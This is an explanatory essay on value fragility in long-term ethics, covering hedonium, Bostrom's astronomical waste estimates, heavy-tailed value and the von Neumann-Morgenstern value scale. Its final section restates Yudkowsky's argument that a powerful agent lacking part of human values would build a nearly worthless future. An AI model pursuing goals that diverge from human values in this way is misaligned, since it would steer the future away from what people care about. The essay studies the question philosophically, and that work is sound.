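# Value fragility and astronomical differences in value between moral views

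## What it means for a future to lose almost all its value

Value fragility is the claim that a small error in the values guiding the future can destroy most of the future's value. It is closely tied to certain moral views, meaning ways of ranking possible futures and gambles over them. On these views, a few uses of cosmic resources would be worth vastly more than anything a civilisation is likely to build unless it aims for those uses. If such a view is right, humanity could survive for billions of years, live well, and still miss nearly all the value it could have achieved. Philosophers who study the long-term future disagree about how large the loss might be, which moral views entail it, and how much weight those views deserve.

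*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a future called "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or in nearby space, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering anyone, Earth's wilderness has recovered, and animals suffer very little.

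Suppose two people judge this future. One is an easygoing liberal, who cares that people get to live the lives they want and has no strong opinion about which lives those are. Abundance and freedom are enough for her, so common-sense utopia is close to the best future she can imagine. The other is a total hedonistic utilitarian, who holds that only pleasure and pain ultimately matter and that twice as much pleasure is twice as good. He had hoped for hedonium, a word Shulman (2012) introduced in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* for computing hardware optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. Shulman observed that if a civilisation colonised the galaxy and spent a significant share of its resources on hedonium, all human and animal life on Earth would be negligible in the hedonist's total.

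The utilitarian accepts all the facts about common-sense utopia. He agrees that its hundred billion people are happy, and he is glad of it, but he still concludes that humanity has wasted almost all the value it could have achieved.

### Putting numbers on a moral view

To say that a future loses almost all its value, we need a unit of value. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that shows how to derive numbers from the way someone ranks gambles. This method is more neutral than measuring amounts of pleasure, which the liberal does not use to rank futures. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had an individual's preferences in mind, but Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the theorem to impartial judgements about which futures are better.

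The theorem covers any ranking of prospects that meets four conditions, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Completeness requires that, of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if A is better than B, replacing B with A in a larger gamble improves that gamble. When a ranking meets all four conditions, there is a value function *v* such that one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected value is higher. A prospect's expected value is the average of *v* over its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

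The theorem leaves the zero point and the size of the unit open, as with a temperature scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill set both by giving extinction the value 0 and a best feasible future the value 1. Extinction means that the human population falls to zero with no morally valuable successor. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

Now take some future F and compare it with a gamble that leads to the best feasible future with probability *p* and to extinction otherwise. When *p* is 0.99, most people would rank the gamble above a middling F. When *p* is 0.01, they would rank F higher. Somewhere in between, the two are equally good. Suppose that this happens at *p* = 0.5, so that F is exactly as good as an even gamble between the best and extinction. Then

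*v*(F) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

In general, the value of F is the *p* at which the two sides of the comparison are equally good. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it achieves more than half the value of a best feasible one. They attach no special importance to that threshold. Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 is as large an improvement as moving from 0.45 to 0.55.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, gives illustrative figures that fit the opening case. Common-sense utopia has a value of 0.8 on a view where value levels off at a ceiling, and 0.0001 on a view where value grows without limit. If the liberal's figure is 0.8, she prefers the gamble to the utopia only if the chance of the best feasible future is above 80%. If the utilitarian's figure is 0.0001, he prefers the gamble at any chance above 1 in 10,000, even though it otherwise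 ends in extinction. The 0.0001 is a placeholder for some tiny positive number, which could be far lower.

This looks reckless, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that even much milder rankings of this sort are not intuitive. They call any future worth at least 0.9 a eutopia, so a 60% chance of eutopia, with extinction otherwise, has an expected value of at least 0.54. If many apparently wonderful futures are worth less than 0.5, one should hope for that gamble over a guarantee of any of them. But a person can hope for the gamble and still think it very wrong to take that risk on behalf of everyone else.

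Each moral view has its own best feasible future, so a value of 1 stands for a different world for the liberal than for the utilitarian. The method doesn't show that the two units are equally large, and putting them on a common scale, known as intertheoretic comparison, is a separate hard problem. What counts as 1 also depends on the percentile in the definition. If fewer than one future in 10,000 contained hedonium on a cosmic scale, the future that the utilitarian wants most would lie above 1, and common-sense utopia would score somewhat higher on his scale.

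Some moral views do not fit the method. Someone may hold that two futures are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Someone else may deny that an outcome can be good impartially, from no one's point of view. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly set such views aside, without calling them unreasonable. But a view need not be utilitarian to fit, since a person can rank all futures by how good they are and still believe that some ways of bringing about the best one are forbidden.

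### The moral views involved

The utilitarian in the opening case combines an answer about populations with an answer about what makes a single life go well. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of its members' wellbeing. Total utilitarianism adds that the right act is the one that makes this sum largest. Neither of these settles what wellbeing consists in, and philosophers have three main accounts of it:

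- Hedonism, in the formulation of Pummer (2017), is the view that pleasure is the only thing good for individuals in itself, and pain the only thing bad for them in itself.
- On objective-list views, several things are good for a person in themselves, usually pleasure among them, along with such goods as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty.
- On preference views, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want.

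Today the choice between these accounts makes little practical difference, because money, health and education tend to give people more pleasure, more of the goods on the list and more of what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this agreement is an accident of present circumstances. A civilisation able to design new kinds of beings could create some that live in bliss without knowledge or friends, and others that have every wish granted but feel very little. The best thing to fill the universe with would then differ from one account to the next. Writers' uses of the word "utilitronium" reflect this difference. According to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, some treat it as a synonym for hedonium, while others use it more broadly for whatever ultimately bears value, such as satisfied preferences.

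The other ingredient is scope sensitivity, which means caring in rough proportion to how much good or bad there is, even at very large scales. If one flood threatens a thousand people and another threatens a million, a fully scope-sensitive person thinks saving the million is about a thousand times as good. To them, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving the million is as good as saving the thousand for certain. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) gives the simplest form of the principle, that two similar lives have twice the value of one. He adds that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists.

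Few people would deny that value grows in proportion to numbers in a case like a flood. This is harder to accept at cosmic scale, where it could make a galaxy of flourishing people worth billions of times as much as a flourishing solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite studies in which the scale of a charitable project often had little effect on how much people would pay for it, though they allow that this may be plain irrationality. Such studies cannot settle whether value keeps growing in proportion to numbers far beyond human experience.

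In the opening case, scope sensitivity accounts for much of the loss that one might attribute to hedonism. If the utilitarian valued the goods on an objective list instead of pleasure, but kept the total view, common-sense utopia would contain exactly what he values, in large amounts. He would still put it near the bottom of his scale, because it leaves billions of galaxies without anyone to enjoy friendship or beauty. Hedonism adds a further loss because even the resources the utopia does use do not produce as much pleasure as they could.

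### Low, zero and negative value

The utilitarian ranks a future worth 0.0001 above extinction, so he would save common-sense utopia from an asteroid if the alternative were an empty solar system. The figure compares the utopia with a better future he could have had. It doesn't measure how life feels to those who live there. MacAskill makes the related point that the step from today's world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from common-sense utopia to the best futures. Someone who holds this view can consistently say that the utopia would be a magnificent improvement on everything in history and that it would lose nearly all the value that was possible.

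A future with zero value is exactly as good as extinction. For a hedonist, a galaxy of busy machines that feel neither pleasure nor pain would have zero value, as would a future in which pleasure and suffering cancelled out. Zero is only a reference point, so using it does not imply that extinction is neutral or harmless. Bostrom counts every premature human extinction as an existential catastrophe but notes that, on some theories of value, certain extinctions may be relatively benign. On such theories, many futures with survivors would have negative value.

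A similar gamble sets the value of futures worse than extinction. Let G be a future so bad that certain extinction is exactly as good as an even gamble between G and the best feasible future. Then 0 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × *v*(G), so *v*(G) = −1. In MacAskill's illustrative figures, the worst feasible future is worth −1 on two views and −10,000 on a third, which limits how good a future can be but not how bad. On that third view, a gamble with a 1-in-10,001 chance of the worst future and the best future otherwise is only as good as extinction. The obvious candidate for such a bad future is one full of dolorium, the opposite of hedonium. Dolorium is Shulman's name for computing hardware optimised for pain.

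Whether a future's value is positive or negative can also depend on a detail of the moral theory. On critical-level views in population ethics, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, and a life below the threshold subtracts value. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a future full of happy but very short lives might then be worse than nothing.

Low value is easy to confuse with zero value, because falling from 1 to 0.0001 loses almost as much as falling from 1 to 0. Bostrom reasons this way when he describes "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a dismal and irreparable form, as comparable in seriousness to extinction. Yet the difference between 0.0001 and 0 is a hundred billion happy people. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* (2026) uses the name Dichotomy for the assumption that futures cluster sharply into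 very good ones and ones roughly as bad as extinction. It presents this as the hidden premise behind treating the improvement of the long-term future as a matter of avoiding catastrophe. The scale itself doesn't support Dichotomy, since a future can have any value between 0 and 1.

### Fragility within a view and disagreement between views

One way to conclude that a future has lost almost all its value is to hold one moral view fixed and change the future slightly. Suppose two civilisations are the same size and equally happy, but in the first people lead very different lives, while in the second everyone lives a near-copy of one life that a designer has optimised. If diversity matters enough, the second has lost almost all its value through a single mistake. This is value fragility in the strict sense. It depends on the shape of one value function, so it can occur even if everyone agrees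 about ethics.

In the opening case, by contrast, the future stays the same and the people judging it differ. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a starker example, a future full of "happiness machines" that experience bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. An objective-list theorist might think that this future had lost almost everything of value. A hedonist would instead think a civilisation of striving, friendship and art was wasteful, because its resources could have supported the machines.

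Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if few futures come close to the best one by its standards, and easygoing if many do. Two easygoing views can still disagree greatly. A conservationist might be content with any future that leaves most of the cosmos untouched, and a settler with any future that spreads flourishing life across many worlds, yet each would regard the other's ideal as a near-total loss. Even if everyone alive shared one fussy view, a small error could lose almost all of the future's value.

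The pessimistic argument about the future uses both claims. If the correct view is fragile, and the people who shape the future hold even slightly different values, they will probably steer towards something that is worth little on the correct view. A default future, in which nobody deliberately and successfully aims at what is best on that view, carries the same risk.

Both claims developed between the early 2000s and the early 2010s. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) listed "whimpers" among the ways humanity's prospects could end. In a whimper, a civilisation survives and advances, but what we value disappears or exists to only a minuscule degree of what was possible. His "shrieks" were advanced futures confined to an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later made the fragility claim, arguing that losing a single dimension of human value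 could leave the future almost worthless. The standard example of the disagreement between moral views, hedonium, comes from Shulman's 2012 essay.

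## How much more value the best use of resources might hold

The value of 0.0001 for common-sense utopia was only a placeholder. An estimate for the hedonistic utilitarian has to combine scale and efficiency. Scale is how much more matter and energy a civilisation could use than a hundred billion people around one star do. Astronomy and physics put rough limits on it. Efficiency is how much more value a unit of energy would produce in its best use than in supporting an ordinary happy life. It depends on facts about consciousness that nobody knows yet, and on what one takes to be valuable.

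### How many lives the stars could support

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, and assumed that it has 10¹³ stars. Published designs suggested that a computer built around a star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain would take 10¹⁷ or fewer. The supercluster could then support

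10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives. A century lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, which makes the loss about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second. Bostrom rounds this to 10²⁹.

He then repeated the sum without simulated people, assuming ten billion biological humans around each star. The supercluster would hold 10²³ of them, and a second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion lives. He did not rely on a much higher estimate, of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, because it assumed that a civilisation could make productive use of all the energy now wasted.

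Bostrom concluded from these numbers that utilitarians should focus on making sure space is settled at all, rather than on settling it sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny share of what they could support, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering the risk of never settling space by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" for the loss from late expansion, but later writers typically use it for the loss from failed or flawed expansion, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes. Flawed expansion is the case that matters for value fragility, since a civilisation could reach every galaxy on time and still fill them with the wrong things.

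The Virgo Supercluster is a small part of what humanity could reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the affectable universe, the part that a civilisation starting from Earth could influence, contains 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, where achievable value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest empty would have one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future.

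Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, extended his own estimate to the same scale. He assumed that a tenth of stars have a habitable planet, and that a billion people could live on each for a billion years, with lifespans of a century. This gives an average of 10¹⁵ lives per star. In an EA Forum entry, Pablo (2022) reports Bostrom's totals as 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars, depending on how fast the probes travel, and around 10³⁵ biological lives or 10⁵⁸ digital ones. The star counts would be too high if other civilisations had already claimed many of the galaxies. More digital lives would be possible if computers could wait for the universe to cool and then do more with the same energy.

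### What a factor of 10²⁰ measures

A hedonist would rather fill the stars with hedonium than with happy people. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman described several separate gains on the way there. Life on Earth uses a tiny part of the Sun's output, and nervous systems use a tiny part of that, so a civilisation could capture far more energy. It could run minds on hardware that needs less energy than neurons. It could also reduce the software to whatever produces pleasure, leaving out the parts that handle digestion, balance or remembering names.

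*Astronomical Waste* (2003) implies that a star could support 10²⁵ simulated people instead of 10¹⁰ biological ones, a factor of 10¹⁵. Bostrom's later totals of 10⁵⁸ simulated lives and 10³⁵ biological ones differ by a factor of 10²³. Bostrom is sometimes credited with calculating that computers could use matter 10²⁰ times as efficiently as brains, but that figure does not appear in *Astronomical Waste*. One way to arrive at it is to compare the ten billion biological people per star from 2003 with the number of people who could be simulated on the faster computer Bostrom assumed in 2014, which would perform about 10⁴⁷ operations per second around a star like the Sun.

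However it is calculated, the ratio depends mostly on how much sunlight a civilisation captures. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and a human brain runs on about 20. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, it performs 5 × 10¹⁵ per joule. Bostrom's 2003 computer design would perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per joule, half the brain's figure. His 2014 design would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁰, which is 50,000 times the brain's figure and close to the limit set by the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information at ordinary temperatures. Depending on which design is feasible, better hardware might therefore allow 50,000 times as much computation per joule as the brain, or no more at all.

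### A worked estimate

The table shows what share of the achievable value common-sense utopia reaches on a linear hedonistic view. It starts with the utopia's hundred billion happy people and improves on it in steps, using the slower computer of 2003.

| Change to the utopia | Assumption | Value compared with the utopia |
|---|---|---|
| Use all the light of one star for happy simulated people | 10²⁵ people at a time instead of 10¹¹, equally happy | 10¹⁴ |
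| Do the same at every reachable star | 10²⁰ stars, each as bright as the Sun | 10³⁴ |
| Replace the simulated people with hedonium | 1,000 times as much pleasure per computation | 10³⁷ |

The utopia achieves 10⁻³⁷ of the value of making full use of every star. This figure also assumes that simulated people are conscious, that their pleasure counts as much as anyone's, that both futures last equally long and that no other civilisation limits expansion. The factor of 1,000 is a guess, based only on the fact that brains do many things besides producing pleasure and that the parts that produce it are seldom fully active. The fraction would be higher if even the 99.99th-percentile future fell well short of making full use of every star.

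The conclusion holds even if the inputs change greatly. With the faster computer, the fraction falls to about 10⁻⁴². If rivals hold 99.9% of the stars, it rises to 10⁻³⁴. If we doubt that computers can be conscious and count only Bostrom's ten billion biological people per star, 10²⁰ stars support 10³⁰ people, and the utopia still achieves only 10⁻¹⁹ of what that larger population would.

Hedonium therefore matters far less when judging common-sense utopia, which is small, than when judging a civilisation that has settled every star and uses all of the light to run happy simulated people. On the figures in the table, that civilisation achieves one thousandth of the possible value, and it would have to turn about half of its resources into hedonium to become mostly great. But if hedonium were only 1.5 times as good per joule as an ordinary happy mind, the same civilisation would achieve two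 thirds of the possible value without any hedonium. The dispute about large futures therefore depends on how much more value the best use of a joule produces than an ordinary good use.

### Why the best uses might be far ahead

Wealth has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are rare but large enough to make up much of the total. The richest person has many thousands of times the average wealth, while the tallest person alive is less than twice as tall as the average adult. A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution in which things at least ten times as large are 10^α times as rare, where α is the exponent. They are ten times as rare if α is 1, but only about three times as rare if α is one half, in which case the few largest things account for most of the total.

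Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that value per unit of resources probably has a heavy tail too. On a linear view, each region of space adds its value separately, so there must be some best arrangement of matter, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement might be a planet with a history lasting epochs, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. The number of possible arrangements is astronomical. If few of the likely ones are even half as good as the best, a civilisation that picks one that is less than half as good loses most of the value it could have had.

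In support, MacAskill and Moorhouse point to heavy tails in wealth, city sizes, citations of scientific papers and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes. The analogy is suggestive, but the heavy tails in wealth and citations have known causes, since money earns more money and researchers cite papers that others have cited. Nobody has identified a comparable mechanism that makes some arrangements of matter better than others, though MacAskill and Moorhouse offer one candidate in a note. If the value of an arrangement is the product of its scores on many dimensions, the products will have a heavy tail even when the individual scores do not.

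Another problem is deciding which arrangements of matter to count. The rarity of hedonium among all possible arrangements is little guide to how much hedonium there will be. Working cars are a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a tonne of metal and glass, yet factories make them every day because people want them. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore speak of likely uses.

The moral power laws hypothesis goes further by considering only what people want. Under this hypothesis, moral value follows a power law across everything that humans like for its own sake and would create or preserve, with each item weighted by how strongly they want it. If this is true, and our descendants do not come to want the most valuable things in particular, they will spend most of their resources on things that add almost nothing to the total value.

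One hedonist argument for the hypothesis starts from neuron counts. The 86 billion neurons in a human brain would be enough for 430 rats, or for nearly 300 million roundworms with 302 neurons each. It is unclear which of these populations could feel the most pleasure. With a thousand times as many neurons, one could build a thousand human brains or one vast brain. Evolution shaped brains for survival and reproduction, so it would be a coincidence if the human design yielded the most pleasure per neuron. Still, people are attached to human minds, and few want hedonium.

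The human brain could still be close to the best design by coincidence, and human-sized minds may have some advantages. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so distant parts of a planet-sized brain would communicate slowly, and it might work much like a group of smaller brains. The argument from neurons makes it likely that something does better than the human brain, but it gives no reason to expect a millionfold improvement rather than a twofold one.

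### Reports of intense experiences

Human experience offers some evidence about the margin. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who thought a few seconds of the bliss before an epileptic seizure worth ten years of life. They doubt that either man would have made the trade. But both men had much the same kind of brain as everyone else, and differently designed minds might be capable of far better experiences.

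Moorhouse and MacAskill also cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), who proposed in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. In 2019 they recruited 110 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and discarded 13 responses that seemed to come from bots or people who were not serious. The other 97 described the three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences of their lives, rated them on a slider from 0 to 10, and estimated how many times more intense the top experience was than the runner-up.

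The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. In the larger of the two samples that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy analysed, the middle half of the answers for pleasure ran from 1.1 to 3. One person answered 99, which helped pull the mean up to 5.1. On the slider, the median scores for the two most pleasurable experiences were 9.6 and 8.5, a ratio of only about 1.1, and 88% of respondents gave a larger ratio when asked directly than their own scores implied. People may bunch their strongest experiences together near the top of the slider because it stops at 10.

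If the top experience is twice as intense as the next, and this doubling repeats further down, six or seven steps are enough to cover a factor of 100. But in a heavy-tailed distribution the gaps are usually widest at the top, so more steps would be needed. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people who each remembered 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. The simulations fitted the answers better when the intensities came from a heavy-tailed distribution than from a bell curve. A power law with an exponent of 1 would also fit the answers well. It predicts a median ratio of exactly 2, with the middle half of the answers between 1.3 and 4. But someone with no real number in mind might also say "twice".

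Another reason for caution is that thirteen respondents gave their second most pleasurable experience a higher slider score than the one they had named as the most pleasurable. Memories of extreme moments may also be unreliable, and some people exaggerate. The researchers describe the study as a pilot that gives tentative support to their hypothesis. They tried to lean against that hypothesis, for instance by dropping answers of 100 or more.

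The survey bears on efficiency because a brain's power consumption changes little from moment to moment. If some experiences are 100 times as intense as others, pleasure per joule also varies by roughly a factor of 100 within a single brain. That would make it more plausible that purpose-built hardware could produce much more pleasure per joule than a brain does, though it is far from a measurement of how much more.

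### Uncertainty about the tail

Moorhouse and MacAskill think their argument holds even for someone who doubts that value has a heavy tail. They say that uncertainty about the tail is enough to make the expected distribution heavy-tailed, because far enough out, a thin tail contributes practically nothing, so the average of a thin tail and a heavy one has the shape of the heavy one. In their note, they cite the economist Martin Weitzman's work on catastrophic climate change, which relies on the same effect. When forecasters use a bell curve but are unsure of its width, averaging over the possible widths makes extreme outcomes much more probable than a single bell curve of typical width would.

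A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the best use of a joule is only 1.25 times as good as an ordinary happy life, and gives 10% to the best use being a million times as good. The expected ratio is

0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 ≈ 100,001.

Almost all of the figure comes from the hypothesis that this person thinks unlikely. By this estimate, a universe full of ordinary happy lives achieves about a hundred-thousandth of its potential value.

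But the answer depends on the choice of unit. In the example, an ordinary happy life counts as 1. If the best use counts as 1 instead, the ordinary life is worth 0.8 on the likely hypothesis and 0.000001 on the unlikely one. Its expected value is then about 0.72, so the same universe is mostly great even though the beliefs haven't changed.

Which calculation is right depends on what the person is uncertain about. If they know how good a happy life is and are unsure only which other hardware could have feelings, the happy life is the natural unit and the first result holds. If they are unsure which moral view is correct, neither unit is the obvious choice, and they need a way to compare value across moral theories (an intertheoretic comparison). The robustness that Moorhouse and MacAskill claim therefore holds for uncertainty about the facts, but extending it to uncertainty about ethics requires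 a further argument.

Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution over the value of humanity's future with tails so heavy that it has no expected value. The average of samples from such a distribution never settles, however many one takes. Someone who adds up value impartially and compares options only by their expected value would then have to conclude that no real option is ever better than another. A known ceiling on value would prevent this, but nobody can be sure where the ceiling is.

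### Diversity and higher pleasures

People who aren't hedonists should also consider the possibility that the best use of resources is better than other uses by an enormous margin. If diversity matters in itself and an exact copy of something adds no value, then a thousand identical spheres are worth as much as one. On the strictest version of this view, changing a single electron in each sphere, so that no two are alike, would make the collection worth a thousand times as much.

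Few people who value diversity are so strict. If a copy is worth half as much as a new life, a universe of copies loses about half of its value, not nearly all of it. The number of worthwhile kinds of life that differ in ways anyone cares about is also limited. If that number is modest, a civilisation might come close to the best outcome with a small share of its resources. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom granted that the value of diversity might grow more slowly as the population rises, but pointed out that the loss from an empty universe remains enormous as long as some significant part of the good keeps adding up.

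John Stuart Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures produces an even sharper break. Some of Mill's successors hold that a little of a higher pleasure, such as understanding a poem, is better than any amount of a lower one, such as eating sweets. Somewhere between the two there must be a pleasure that just counts as higher and a nearly identical one that does not, and a future with only the second loses everything that matters most. This view violates the continuity condition behind the 0-to-1 scale, because no gamble on the higher pleasure, however small the chance of winning, is exactly as good as getting the lower one for certain. The view may therefore imply that a small change is disastrous, but the loss cannot be given a number on that scale.

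A sharp line between what has value and what doesn't is not enough to make the best futures rare. If every conscious being were equally valuable and everything else worthless, the line would fall at the edge of consciousness, and a civilisation that stayed on the right side of it could do almost anything it liked without losing much value. To show that most futures fall far short of the best, one has to show that few likely futures are on the valuable side of the line, or that value keeps rising steeply beyond it.

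Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that, for people who value friendship, love or art, the best possible forms of these may be as far above human experience as the best possible pleasure. For example, two minds might know each other more intimately than any human couple does. There is even less evidence for this than for the claim about pleasure, on which there is at least a pilot survey.

### Whether the shape is a power law

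People often use "power law" loosely for any distribution in which the best cases are far better than the rest. A literal power law is at best an approximation here, because it has no maximum, while resources are finite and so presumably have some best possible arrangement. The general argument depends only on the best uses being rare and far better than what people would otherwise choose.

The exact shape of the distribution still matters for numerical estimates. A lognormal distribution arises when many independent factors multiply together. If it has a moderate spread, with a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm, an arrangement at the 99.99th percentile is about 41 times as good as the median one. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, it is 5,000 times as good. For the best arrangement in a trillion, the figures are about 1,100 and 500 billion. A civilisation searching for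 the most valuable arrangement would consider a great many candidates, so it would reach the range where the two estimates differ by a factor of hundreds of millions, and no one has data that could show which distribution is right there.

### Whether pleasure comes in units

A more basic doubt is whether pleasure per joule is a meaningful quantity at all. Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman, compares the idea with asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. We could call the units of fear and pride "fearons" and "pridons", but the question has no answer until someone explains what counts as one of each. Knutsson thinks units of pleasure and pain may have the same problem.

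One proposal is to count just-noticeable differences. In a thought experiment by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, an experimenter raises someone's pleasure from a neutral state by tiny amounts and counts one step each time the person notices a change. The wider the range of human pleasure, the more steps the person will report before reaching the limit. This gives some meaning to the claim that one person's range is wider than another's. But Knutsson points out that engineers could build hardware to register as many noticeable differences as possible, and that we might deny that it was especially happy or miserable despite its high count.

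He adds that hedonium need not feel intense. A hedonistic utilitarian wants the largest sum of pleasure, which might come from a few ecstatic minds or from a huge number of mildly contented ones. Nobody knows which would take fewer resources.

Knutsson's objection affects some parts of the worked estimate more than others. The step from 10¹¹ to 10⁴⁵ people assumes only that many equally happy lives contain more happiness than few, which doesn't require defining a unit of pleasure. The factor of 1,000 for hedonium does require comparing an ordinary mind with a very strange one. Without that factor, common-sense utopia still falls short by a factor of 10³⁴. But the claim that the civilisation that fills every star with happy simulated people has wasted 99.9% of the possible value depends entirely on that comparison.

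Even the number of lives is an imprecise measure, because digital minds might copy themselves, merge, share memories or live almost forever, and a swarm of them might have no clear individuals to count. Pablo notes that the totals use humans as the unit only for convenience.

### Whether pain is as cheap as pleasure

Shulman uses H for the pleasure per joule that hedonium would produce, and D for the pain per joule of dolorium. For a hedonist, the net value of settling a galaxy is roughly the expected energy spent on hedonium times H, minus the expected energy spent on dolorium times D. Shulman assumes by default that H = D.

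He argues this even though the worst human pains seem stronger than the best pleasures. An animal loses far more offspring by dying than it gains by mating once, so natural selection would have favored making injury hurt more than sex pleases. Someone designing hedonium doesn't face that pressure and can set pleasure to its maximum. And if pleasure must involve memory, reflection or decision-making to count, pain presumably must too, which would take similar extra resources.

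In the comments on *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy. If pain goes with disorder and pleasure with order, pleasure will always be harder to produce and maintain. Shulman replied that evolution created this connection by attaching pain to damage, and that an artificial mind need not copy it. Gwern then distinguished between minds that are cut off from the world and minds that know the truth about it. A mind that knows the truth and takes pleasure in the state of the universe can be happy only if someone first puts the universe in order. This is a fair reply, but it may not apply to hedonium, which as Shulman defines it could be cut off from the world entirely.

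Knutsson raises a different objection, that H and D are rates for finished hardware and leave out the resources needed to design and build it. Dolorium might be easier to make than hedonium even if it ran no more efficiently. Knutsson also asks how the data about human choices that Shulman appeals to could support a claim about such devices, since no human has ever been one and Shulman doesn't explain the connection.

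An asymmetry between pain and pleasure could turn a seemingly excellent future into a bad one. Imagine a civilisation that spends 99% of its energy on hedonium and 1% on dolorium. If H = D, it achieves 98% of the possible value. If a unit of energy can produce 100 times as much pain as pleasure, the pain slightly outweighs the pleasure and the future is a little worse than extinction. This asymmetry doesn't change the difference in value between common-sense utopia and a universe of pure hedonium, because neither contains any dolorium. A person may also think that a given amount of pain matters more than the same amount of pleasure, in which case a little dolorium would do the same damage even if H = D.

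### Whether anyone has values about hedonium

All of this assumes that there is a fact about how good hedonium is by the standards of the person judging, and there may not be. Human values developed on Earth, in response to families, food, rivals and weather. A self-described hedonist might learn everything about hedonium and a dozen variants of it, each running different computations, and find that he has no preference among them. More time to reflect would not help, because nothing in his values determines which is better. By his standards, it would be false that one variant is a trillion times as good as the others.

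This is a strong objection for anyone who thinks that morality depends on what people value. A cruder version holds that human desires cannot miss most of what matters, because nothing can be more valuable than people take it to be. That conclusion doesn't follow, because people disagree, and what satisfies the majority may still be a near-total loss by one person's standards. People also make mistakes about their own values, as when they get what they wanted and are disappointed.

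The version about indeterminacy is harder to answer. One reply is that people do form definite opinions about cases far outside their experience. Some conclude, after long reflection, that the lives of all insects together matter more than those of all humans. It is hard to tell whether they have discovered what they cared about all along or adopted a new opinion.

A better reply is that indeterminate values can still imply a definite loss. Suppose a person's values leave open whether hedonium is ten times or a million times as good per joule as an ordinary happy life, but rule out anything below ten. Then a universe of ordinary happy lives achieves at most a tenth of the possible value. If the person's values also leave open that hedonium is no better than an ordinary happy life, there is no fact about whether that universe has lost any value. The reply therefore works only for people whose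 values favour hedonium by a clear margin, and many people feel no pull towards it when asked to imagine a galaxy of it.

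## Why one missing good can cancel the rest

People who are not drawn to hedonium may still think that a future could lose nearly all its value by lacking something that the value of everything else depends on. Yudkowsky (2009) argued in *Value is Fragile* that human values include several things of this kind. A mind could share all but one of our values and still fill the universe with something worthless.

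### The argument in premises

Yudkowsky's thesis is that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. The inheritance has to include what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards people use when they revise their moral beliefs. He did not lay the argument out step by step, but it has roughly this form:

1. Valuable things come about only because some agent aims at them.
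2. Human value has many dimensions, which we owe to the accidents of our evolution. Another mind could have most of them and lack the rest.
3. A powerful agent that lacks one dimension will therefore build a future without the corresponding good.
4. For several of these goods, a future without it is nearly worthless, however much it has of the others.
5. So a future loses almost all its value unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail.

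The first premise is false as a claim about the past, since natural selection produced animals that enjoy their lives although no one was aiming at enjoyment. The premise is more plausible for a future in which powerful agents use nearly all matter for their own ends, because they would leave little room for good things to arise by accident.

Yudkowsky grants that some goods could disappear without ruining the future, but the argument does not establish how many are critical or how many an agent is likely to lack. Suppose that human value has 30 dimensions and three are critical. An agent that lacks one dimension at random has a 10% chance of lacking a critical one, while an agent that lacks ten at random has a 72% chance of lacking at least one. The argument is therefore much stronger for minds that have little in common with ours than for minds that differ in one respect.

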